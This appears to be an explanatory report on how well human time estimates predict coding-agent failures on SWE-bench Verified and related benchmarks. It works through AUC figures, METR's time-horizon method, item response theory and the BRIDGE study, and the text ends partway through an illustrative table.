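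If a manager held back every issue estimated to take more than an hour, that would keep 45 issues from this model, including 28 of the 118 it would fail to resolve. The model would still be given the other 90. Lowering the cutoff to 15 minutes would hold back 94 of the 118 failures, but also 212 issues that the model would have resolved.

The middle label, 15 minutes to 1 hour, is the least informative. The chance that Claude Opus 4.5 fails an issue is 24% without any label and 25% with this one. More than half of the issues in the benchmark have this label, so for them the estimate barely changes the forecast.

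Different agents fail on some of the same short issues. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 issues and found 55 that none of them resolved. At least 12 of the 55 have an estimate of under an hour, including four in the shortest bucket.

### The AUC of the time label

The same counts give the label's AUC. The 118 failures and 382 successes form 118 × 382 = 45,076 pairs to compare.

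The label ranks a pair correctly when the failed issue is in a longer bucket than the resolved one:

- The 66 failures in the middle bucket beat the 170 successes in the shortest bucket, which makes 66 × 170 = 11,220 pairs.
- The 25 failures in the 1-to-4-hour bucket beat the 365 successes in the two shorter buckets, for another 9,125.
- The three failures in the longest bucket beat all 382 successes, for another 1,146.

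That comes to 21,491 correct pairs. Another 24 × 170 + 66 × 195 + 25 × 17 = 17,375 pairs are ties, with both issues in the same bucket. In the remaining 6,210 pairs, the failed issue has the shorter estimate. If each tie counts as half a correct pair, the AUC is (21,491 + 8,687.5) / 45,076, or 0.67.

A value of 0.67 is clearly better than guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.72. When the two issues have different labels, the labels rank them correctly 78% of the time, but 39% of pairs have the same label. If all 118 failures were in the longest buckets available, four coarse labels could still only reach 0.85 for this model. The actual value is about halfway between guessing and that limit.

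Inaccurate labels probably lower the figure too. METR's timings suggest that many issues in the shortest bucket belong in a longer one, so measured times for every issue might predict failure better than the labels do. They would also break the ties between issues in the same bucket.

The same calculation for other models gives the values below. Where the rounded percentages fit two sets of counts, the table shows both results.

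| Model | Resolve rate | Failures | Failures in the middle bucket | AUC of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Agentless | 36.2% | 319 | 188 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41.4% | 293 | 166 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 228 | 136 or 137 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 150 | 85 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 118 | 66 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 31 or 32 | 0.62 |
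| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 19 | 12 or 13 | 0.52 or 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 18 | 12 or 13 | 0.50 or 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 15 | 7 or 8 | 0.61 or 0.64 |

The label predicts failure about equally well for the first five models, although the strongest of them fails on just over a third as many issues as the weakest. It predicts failure much less well for the seven models that score 95% or more, where the AUC averages about 0.55 (0.5 is chance). The AUCs for individual top models are imprecise, with a margin of about ±0.15 for Claude Opus 5 and ±0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 5 might therefore still follow the pattern of the first five models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro very probably doesn't.

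Models of similar strength can also differ in AUC. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 both resolve 79.6% of issues, but the AUC is 0.63 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 5.

### How much 45 long issues can tell

Claude Opus 4.5 resolves 17 of the 42 issues in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. If these are a sample of all issues of this kind, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 27% and 56%. Even 56% is well below its 88% in the shortest bucket, so we can be confident that the rate drops, but not by how much.

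The same 42 issues are too few to show reliably whether the strongest models do somewhat worse on long issues than on short ones. Claude Opus 5 resolves 38 of them, which is compatible with a true rate between 78% and 96%. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolves all 42, but its true rate could still be as low as 92%.

The three longest issues are too few to estimate any single model's solve rate. A model that resolves none of them could have a true rate as high as 71%, and one that resolves all three could have a rate as low as 29%. The results across models are still informative, since all seven of the top models resolve all three, while most models scoring below 78% resolve one or none. But testing more models on the same three issues only shows more precisely how hard those three are, not how models do in general on issues that take more than four hours.

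### Other programming languages

*Multi-SWE-bench* is a better test of long jobs because 608 of its 1,632 issues have an estimate of an hour or more. The issues come from projects in seven languages other than Python. The table shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with a version of OpenHands adapted for these languages. The first row, Python, shows its results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Language | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 hour | Over 1 hour | AUC of the label |
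|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 139 of 194 (72%) | 117 of 261 (45%) | 5 of 45 (11%) | 0.68 |
| Java | 13 of 27 (48%) | 15 of 65 (23%) | 0 of 36 (0%) | 0.76 |
| C++ | 9 of 28 (32%) | 9 of 59 (15%) | 1 of 42 (2%) | 0.73 |
| JavaScript | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 105 (8%) | 7 of 241 (3%) | 0.67 |
| Rust | 14 of 66 (21%) | 17 of 126 (13%) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 0.55 |
| C | 4 of 30 (13%) | 6 of 54 (11%) | 1 of 44 (2%) | 0.65 |
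| Go | 16 of 141 (11%) | 14 of 153 (9%) | 2 of 134 (1%) | 0.65 |
| TypeScript | 2 of 72 (3%) | 2 of 88 (2%) | 1 of 64 (2%) | 0.56 |

The rate falls at each step in every language except Rust, where the long issues do slightly better than the middling ones. If one compares only issues in the same language, the AUC across the seven new languages is 0.64, close to the 0.68 for Python. This is good evidence that the link between estimated time and failure isn't a quirk of twelve Python projects. (The agent resolved only 151 of the 1,632 issues, so the values for single languages are rough, above all the one for TypeScript.)

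Solve rates for the same estimated time differ between languages. The agent resolved 72% of the shortest Python issues but 13% of the shortest C issues, which is about its rate for Python issues of more than an hour. So a ten-minute estimate doesn't predict success by itself. Time estimates are mostly useful for ranking issues within one language.

*Multi-SWE-bench* gives several reasons for the lower solve rates outside Python, including that developers originally tuned the scaffolds for Python and that languages such as C and Rust require programmers to handle memory management and complex build systems. Neither reason is obviously related to how long an engineer who uses the language every day would need.

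The time labels may not mean quite the same thing in each language. Different annotators judged each language's issues, and they put 68% of the JavaScript issues above an hour but only 31% of the Go issues. Reference patches for these longer issues average 92 changed lines in JavaScript and 239 in Go.

A limit on the agents' rounds of interaction may explain part of the link between estimated time and solve rate. SWE-agent and OpenHands both stopped after 50 rounds in these runs, and the study found that agents often failed because they ran out of rounds, sometimes before submitting anything. Agents are more likely to reach the limit on issues that take more steps. A higher limit might have made the drop less steep, though nobody seems to have tested that on these issues.

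### Freelance jobs and issues with images

SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark, gives its tasks prices rather than time estimates. *Multi-SWE-bench* reports that SWE-Lancer has more than 1,400 freelance JavaScript and TypeScript jobs from the hiring platform Upwork, some technical and some managerial. Price is a rougher measure of effort than an estimate in minutes, because a client may pay more for a job that is urgent or that few freelancers want, and the price can cover communication and revisions as well as the fix. A failure on an expensive job is therefore weaker evidence about time than a failure on an issue with a long estimate.

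Yang and colleagues published no resolve rates by time label for SWE-bench Multimodal, whose JavaScript issues come with images, but its mix of labels allows a rough check of whether time alone explains resolve rates. In the labelled sample, 13% of the issues are in the shortest bucket, 43% are in the middle one and 44% are above an hour, a much larger share of long jobs than in SWE-bench Verified. If only time mattered, an agent's resolve rates by bucket on Verified's Python issues should predict its overall resolve rate on the JavaScript ones.

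For GPT-4o with SWE-agent, the Python rates were 25.8%, 16.1% and 4.4%. Weighting them by the new mix gives an expected total of 12.2%. Yang and colleagues measured between 9.2% and 12.2%, depending on the version of the scaffold. Estimated time therefore predicted the total fairly well for SWE-agent, but not for GPT-4o with Agentless, where the same calculation gives 20% and the measured rate was 3.1%. Agentless looks for the fault with methods designed around how Python code is written, and these often missed components that JavaScript developers had defined in another style.

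The good match for SWE-agent is probably a coincidence as well. Its best version resolved 63 of the 517 test issues, and 56 of those came from two of the twelve projects, a mapping library and a diagram editor. It resolved nothing in six other projects, including Grommet, a library of interface components whose reference patches typically change only eight lines. The mapping library's patches typically change 32 lines, yet the agent resolved 52% of its issues.

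## How does METR use human time to predict success and failure?

Resolve rates by bucket show that agents fail more often on longer issues, but four buckets give only a rough idea of the length at which a particular agent starts to fail. METR estimates this length more precisely, mostly using measured times instead of labels. It times skilled people on tasks that take from a second to 30 hours, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time for a task. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

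A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed people to a curve

The first version of the method, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA supplies 66 single-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST supplies 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, a person needs 9 minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data between two formats. The other seven tasks, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

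METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks scored on a scale, the model had to reach the target METR had set for the people. On RE-Bench, it had to match the average score people reached in about eight hours.

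METR then fits this formula to each model's results:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for x = 0, about 0.88 for x = 2 and about 0.12 for x = −2. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

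The formula means that the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where β is the slope. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds, and if β is 0, length makes no difference.

The human times give t for every task, so METR only has to fit h and β to the model's successes and failures. Item response theory uses a similar formula but infers each task's difficulty from the results. METR weights each task in a family of n similar tasks by 1/√n, so that a model can't gain a long horizon by being good at one kind of puzzle.

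### A worked prediction for o1

OpenAI's o1 has a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes on these tasks. METR found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so if the factor for o1 is five, its slope β satisfies 5^β = 4. This gives β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86.

A 3.9-minute task is a tenth as long as o1's horizon, so the odds of success are 10^0.86, or about 7.3 to 1, a chance of 88%. The same calculation gives 56% for a 30-minute task and 28% for a 120-minute one. Using four or six instead of five changes these predictions by at most three points.

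The three lengths are the values METR assigned to the first three time buckets of SWE-bench Verified, so the predictions can be compared with o1's results there. *Multi-SWE-bench* reports the actual rates below for o1 with the Agentless scaffold. The last column gives the task length at which the curve predicts the actual rate.

| Time bucket | Assigned length | Predicted | Actual | Length that fits the actual rate |
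|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 88% | 68% | 16 min |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 min | 56% | 40% | 62 min |
| Over 1 hour | 120 min (480 for three issues) | 26% | 9% | 9.7 hours |

The curve ranks the buckets correctly but overestimates o1's success rate in every one. It predicts that o1 would resolve about 327 of the 500 issues, but o1 resolved 241.

Labels that are too low could explain the first two rows. The four short issues that METR timed took 33 minutes on average, so it is quite possible that issues in that bucket typically take 16 minutes. The third row is harder to explain this way, because the two long issues METR timed took between two and three hours, not ten. Chance is not a good explanation either, because o1 resolved 4 of 45 issues, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 21%, but hardly 26%.

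The scaffold may account for part of the gap. METR ran o1 on its own tasks with a scaffold that lets the model choose its next action. Agentless doesn't give the model that choice. Long issues may also contain some other difficulty that METR's tasks mostly lack.

### How closely success follows length

Across METR's whole task suite, the logarithm of human time is a good predictor of a task's success rate averaged over all of METR's models, with an R² of about 0.83.

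Human time should predict success less well on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. METR's result averages over models, which removes much of the scatter that any one model's results would show. METR's longest task also takes more than 100,000 times as long as its shortest, whereas 91% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified have an assigned length of either 3.9 or 30 minutes. If METR's tasks were spread evenly over their range on a log scale, the same slope and scatter would give an R² of only about 0.4 for the SWE-bench Verified labels.

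Some of the fit also comes from differences between the three collections. GPT-4o succeeded on 98% of SWAA tasks, 30% of HCAST tasks and none of the RE-Bench tasks. The collections contain very different kinds of work, which would produce a strong relationship between length and success even if length predicted little within each collection. METR notes a jump in success rates just above one minute, between the SWAA and HCAST tasks.

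Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, later reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on a newer set of 228 tasks, replacing the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and that its relationship with log time is close to a straight line elsewhere. On this evidence, getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all twelve measures they tried.

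Overhead in METR's timings may be one cause of the flat stretch. Reading instructions and submitting work took up much of the time on short tasks, so two of these tasks can have different recorded times but require nearly the same amount of real work.

The flat stretch covers the assigned lengths of the two shortest buckets, 3.9 and 30 minutes. o1 resolved 68% of the issues in one and 40% in the other, but models would do about equally well in both if SWE-bench Verified behaved like METR's tasks and the labels were accurate. The buckets must therefore differ in more than a few minutes of work. Perhaps the true times are longer than the labels and fall outside the flat stretch, or the labels contain information about patch size that measured times would not.

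Length is also a weak predictor of which tasks near the horizon a model will fail. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task of this length, all six runs would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in the whole data set, where repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from length alone.

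Different models also tend to fail the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that success rates on individual tasks have an average correlation of 0.71 between pairs of models. Some of this correlation exists because all models do worse on long tasks. METR removed this effect by calculating how far each model did better or worse than its own curve predicted, as a fraction of the prediction. A model that succeeds 75% of the time on a task where its curve predicts 50% gets a value of +0.5. These values still correlate at 0.38.

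If length were the only thing that made a task hard for every model, the second correlation would be close to zero. It isn't, so models share difficulties that length doesn't measure. Errors in the human times probably explain part of the correlation, though. If only one of METR's baseliners completed a task, and that person was unusually fast, the recorded length is too short, and every model will seem to do worse on the task than expected.

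### The same method on SWE-bench Verified

METR also applied its formula to SWE-bench Verified, using the assigned lengths above as human times. For the longest bucket, it used 16 hours as the upper end, which gives an assigned length of 480 minutes. It treated issues from the same project as one family and took the model results from the benchmark's official repository of submissions.

The table shows the horizons METR found for six models on both sets of tasks. The last column corrects the SWE-bench figures using METR's own timings of six issues.

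| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified, using labels | SWE-bench Verified, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 18 min |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 20 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 min | 5.9 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 17 min | 60 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min | 93 min |

With the labels, horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time was 143 days for models released in 2024 and 207 days for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

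METR attributes the faster growth at least partly to the labels. The weak models' horizons depend heavily on the shortest bucket, where the labels are furthest below the measured times, so their horizons are much too short. The strong models' horizons depend more on the longer buckets, where the labels are about right. This exaggerates the gap between weak and strong models and makes progress look faster than it is.

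The choice of one minute as the lower end of the shortest bucket adds to this. OpenAI's form gave no lower end, and the bucket's assigned length is a geometric mean, which is sensitive to the lower end chosen. With five minutes instead of one, the assigned length would be 8.7 minutes instead of 3.9, and a typical issue in the 1-to-4-hour bucket would be 14 times as long as one in the shortest bucket, not 31 times. The horizons of 0.8 and 1.2 minutes for the two weakest models are extrapolations, because no issue in the benchmark has an assigned length below 3.9 minutes.

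METR's timed issues allow a rough estimate of how much the labels affect the horizon's doubling time. Issues with a label of 3.9 minutes took an average of 32.9 minutes, and those with a label of 120 minutes took 131.6. A straight line through these two points on a log scale converts any label time or horizon to a corrected one. Doubling the label time raises the corrected time by only about 32%, so the horizon's doubling time lengthens from 70 days to about 173.

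From GPT-4 1106 to o1, the horizon grew 43-fold when calculated from the labels. After the correction, it grew 4.6-fold, the same as on METR's own tasks. Such close agreement is partly luck, because the correction relies on six issues, none of them from the middle bucket. The correction also puts a typical issue in that bucket at 75 minutes, which is above the label's upper limit. Still, the result shows that inaccurate labels could explain all of the extra growth over METR's tasks.

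The scaffold can also change a model's horizon almost fourfold on the same issues. Fitting the curve to o1's results with Agentless gives a horizon of about 14 minutes on the label scale, compared with METR's 51, so METR must have used a submission with a stronger agent.

The method stops working on this benchmark for the newest models. The slope, β, can be calculated from how much the odds of success fall between two buckets. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds fall 16-fold from the shortest bucket to the 1-to-4-hour bucket, which gives a β of about 0.8, close to o1's value above. β is about 0.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol does slightly better on the longer issues, so its β is about zero and the formula gives no meaningful horizon.

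METR's curve approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter, so it doesn't account for failures unrelated to length. Such failures hardly affect the curve for a model that fails half of all issues, but if a model fails only 4%, a few faulty tests could cause most of its failures. METR warns that measuring horizons at success rates of 95% or more requires very large task sets with almost no labeling errors.

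Slopes seem to differ less on METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on eleven of their twelve measures, one slope shared by all models predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slope for each model.

### Horizons in 2026

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), it has 228 tasks, 155 of which were among the original 170, so METR dropped 15 tasks and added 73. The new tasks take people longer and the removed ones were flawed, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the release. The post also reports that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

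Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the start of the year, at about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

With the five-hour horizon and the same slope as in the o1 example, the curve predicts that Claude Opus 4.5 resolves 98% of the shortest issues in SWE-bench Verified, 88% of the middle ones and 69% of those in the 1-to-4-hour bucket. On the Vals AI leaderboard, the model resolves 88%, 75% and 40%. The curve predicts about 51 failures in total, fewer than half of the actual 118. As with o1, it ranks the buckets correctly but overestimates the success rate in each.

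Replacing the labels with METR's measured times makes the prediction more accurate for the short issues. At 32.9 minutes, the predicted rate is 87%, almost exactly the actual rate. At 131.6 minutes, the predicted rate is still too high, at 67% compared with an actual rate of 40%. Both o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 do much worse on the long issues than their horizons predict, which suggests that these issues are harder for models than METR's tasks of the same length.

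By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models. That month it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its next major update came in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which presented METR's evidence on models that could speed up AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, so one time horizon can't predict failure equally well for both.

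### Failed attempts, guessed times and too few long tasks

METR's human times leave out failed attempts. Suppose four people try a task, and one finishes in two hours while the other three give up after five hours. METR records the task's length as two hours. For HCAST, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes, so leaving out failures affects a large share of the data.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defends METR's choice to time tasks using only successful human attempts. Many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the right expertise or getting bored. The payment scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up so that they could move on to a task that was likely to pay better. METR accepts that this choice makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, and that it therefore underestimates the models.

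ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's choice to leave out failed attempts therefore has little effect on comparisons between models, but the horizons in hours are uncertain.

A related objection is that people also fail long tasks. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. When METR fitted its curve to people instead of models, their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR reasonably considers this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, but nobody knows what it would be under better incentives.

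Leaving out failed human attempts loses information that would help predict model failures. Two tasks can each take two hours for the people who finish them, even if everyone finishes the first and hardly anyone finishes the second. The second task is probably harder for models too, but METR's formula predicts the same chance of success for both. The SWE-bench Verified labels lack the same information, because OpenAI's annotators had to assume that the engineer would succeed.

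The lack of long tasks is more serious for the strongest models. METR (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that even the new set has relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. So the 50% point for these models depends on a handful of failures. Cotra adds that the times for long tasks are more often guesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 task lengths are expert estimates, because METR had no valid measurement or too few successes.

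Random errors in the human times also weaken the measured relationship between task length and success, so the fitted curve is flatter than the true one. For a model that succeeds on most of the tasks, the flatter curve crosses 80% at too short a task length and 50% at too long a one, which makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this could reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

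Applied separately, this correction would lower Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon to about 8 hours, while the one for failed attempts would raise it to between 15 and 18. Both results are well within the confidence interval that Cotra quotes.

ErnestScribbler points out another possible bias, which is that METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they would if the people who did the short tasks had done them. This could change the doubling time as well as the horizons. No one has estimated the effect yet, and testing for it would require data on individual baseliners that METR has not released.

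## Does the difficulty seen in model results line up with human time?

The difficulty inferred from models' results follows human time closely across METR's tasks, which take people from a second to 30 hours. The link is much weaker within SWE-bench Verified, where the rank correlation is around 0.3. Most issues in that benchmark take people fairly similar amounts of time, which probably explains much of the difference.

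METR uses its formula to test how well human time predicts a model's results. Researchers can also estimate difficulty directly from the results. An issue that only the strongest agents resolve is hard for agents, however long a person would need. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models used to score exams such as the SAT, applies this idea to estimate a difficulty score for each task.

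### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version of IRT is the one-parameter or Rasch model, which Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply to coding agents. Each agent has an ability, θ, and each issue has a difficulty, b. The chance that the agent resolves the issue is

p(success) = σ(θ − b)

where σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula. An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an issue with a difficulty of 0, a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1, and a 12% chance if it is 3.

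A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best explain which agents resolved which issues. Only the differences between θ and b matter, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change the predictions. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a difficulty of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular number of minutes.

Unlike a plain failure rate, IRT takes into account which agents tried each issue. Suppose five of ten weak agents resolve one issue, and five of ten strong agents resolve another. Both issues have a failure rate of 50%, but IRT rates the second as harder. If every agent has tried every issue, the Rasch model ranks the issues in the same order as their failure rates.

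The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each issue:

p(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination measures how sharply an issue separates weak agents from strong ones. The table shows the chance of success on two issues with a difficulty of 0.

| Issue | Agent with θ = −1 | Agent with θ = 0 | Agent with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| a = 3 | 5% | 50% | 95% |

Failing the second issue is strong evidence that an agent is weak, but failing the first is only slight evidence because strong agents often fail it too.

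METR's formula looks almost the same as the two-parameter IRT model, but it sets each task's difficulty to the logarithm of the human time instead of learning it from results. It also has one slope per agent instead of one per task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives practical reasons for these choices. METR can fit each agent separately, while in IRT an agent's ability score may change when other agents are added to the data. METR's result is already in minutes, and its formula has far fewer numbers to estimate.

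*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 134 leaderboard submissions and 468 issues from SWE-bench Verified. This takes 1,070 fitted numbers, while METR's formula would need 268. The two-parameter model matched 86.8% of the results, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common outcome, but these were the same results it had been fitted to.

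METR's formula assigns the same difficulty to all tasks that take a human 30 minutes, even if models find some harder than others. Item response theory (IRT) can assign them different difficulties, but it needs results from agents that have already tried the tasks. Ge and colleagues put the cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. For a new issue, a manager can get a time estimate, but can get an IRT difficulty only if someone predicts it from other features of the issue.

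### Turning difficulty into minutes

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used human times to express the IRT scale in minutes. They collected agents' successes and failures on METR's original 170 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (work tasks from 44 occupations) and Cybench (computer security puzzles). They ran some of the agents themselves and took the other results from METR's data and public leaderboards. They had results for about 51% of possible agent-task pairs. They counted repeated METR runs of a model on the same task as one success if at least half of the runs succeeded.

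The two-parameter model was fitted to all the benchmarks at once, without using any human times. A straight line then fitted between the learned difficulty of METR's tasks and the logarithm of human time had an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task two units harder than another should take a person about five times as long.

This is good evidence that model difficulty and human time are related, because the difficulties came only from model results. But METR had already found an R² of about 0.83 between human time and plain success rates on these tasks, so the more elaborate method does not improve the fit. Both figures are also partly due to the very different kinds of tasks in METR's three collections.

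Even with an R² of 0.81, the time predicted for a single task can be far off. If METR's tasks were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, the typical error would be a factor of about four in either direction. Some of this error comes from noise in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. This noise would account for somewhat under a third of the scatter for tasks that one person timed, and about half for tasks whose length a researcher guessed. The rest must come from noise in the model results or from real differences between what is hard for models and what takes people a long time.

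### BRIDGE's predictions for SWE-bench Verified

Two benchmarks can share one difficulty scale only if some models have results on both. In the BRIDGE data, only six models have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified: GPT-4 1106, GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3 Opus, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More than a hundred other agents help rank the SWE-bench issues, but they have no results on METR's tasks. The six models may have done unusually well on SWE-bench Verified, for example because developers had tuned their scaffolds for it. If so, all the issues would look easier than they are and all the predicted times would be too short, though the order of the issues would hardly change.

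Liu, Gala and colleagues converted each issue's difficulty to minutes and checked whether the result fell in the time bucket the annotators had chosen. For comparison, they asked language models to estimate the time from a description of the issue. The table shows how often the predictions fell in the right bucket. The last column shows the result of giving every issue the most common label.

| Time bucket | Issues | BRIDGE | GPT-5.2's estimates | Always "15 min to 1 hour" |
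|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% | 76% | 0% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| All | 500 | 41.6% | 6.6% | 52.2% |
| Weighted kappa | | 0.231 | 0.003 | 0 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises near misses less than large ones. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. BRIDGE is correct less often than a baseline that gives every issue the same label, but its kappa shows that its predictions contain some information about human time. The median prediction also rises from each bucket to the next.

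BRIDGE does better than GPT-5.2, but the comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was instructed to assume that the engineer would write proper tests, follow the project's conventions and check that nothing else broke. OpenAI's question to the annotators included none of these assumptions, and the annotators had seen the reference patch. Both differences would tend to lengthen GPT-5.2's estimates, and it got 76% of the 1-to-4-hour issues right but none of the shorter ones. The other language model, Gemini 3 Pro, also gave estimates too close together to separate the longer buckets.

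The other baseline replaces IRT with plain success rates and converts them to minutes in the same way. Its predicted times were consistently too short. Models as old as GPT-2 tried METR's tasks, while most of the SWE-bench results come from much stronger agents. A task that half of the strong agents fail is harder than one that half of the older models fail, but both tasks have the same success rate.

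BRIDGE's predictions are probably also too short. They cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, although more than 60% of the issues are labeled as taking more than 15 minutes. Its 77% accuracy in the shortest bucket may therefore be mostly due to its tendency to predict short times.

METR's timings also suggest this. BRIDGE learned its conversion from the times of METR's baseliners, who finished only one of four issues from the shortest bucket in under 15 minutes. A method that predicted baseliner times perfectly would put many of these issues in a longer bucket and score badly against the labels. When METR's measured times replace the labels, models' time horizons on SWE-bench Verified are two to four times as long as on METR's own tasks. Models therefore seem to do better on these issues than on METR tasks of the same length, so a method that infers human time from model results would underestimate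 it.

The results on Cybench look better. Liu, Gala and colleagues compared their predictions with the time the first human team needed to solve each puzzle, and 12 of 13 predictions were within a factor of two. GPT-5.2's predictions were that close for one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro's for five and the success-rate baseline's for two. But the sample is small and includes only puzzles that at least one model had solved.

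A single conversion from difficulty to minutes is unlikely to work for every kind of task. METR (2026) reports that models' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on its software and research tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A conversion based on software tasks would greatly overestimate how long people need for visual ones. SWE-bench Verified is much closer to METR's software and research tasks than visual computer use is, but a smaller error of the same kind could still affect it.

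### Why the correlation is weaker over a narrow range

The correlation between human time and difficulty for models depends on how widely the times vary and on how closely difficulty follows time. The times in SWE-bench Verified cover a much narrower range than those of METR's tasks.

Suppose a task's difficulty rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in human time, and every task is also half a unit easier or harder than this rule gives. The table shows ten invented tasks, two for each human time.

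| Human time | Difficulty of the easier task | Difficulty of the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 minute | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 minutes | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 minutes | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 minutes | 4.5 | 5.5 |

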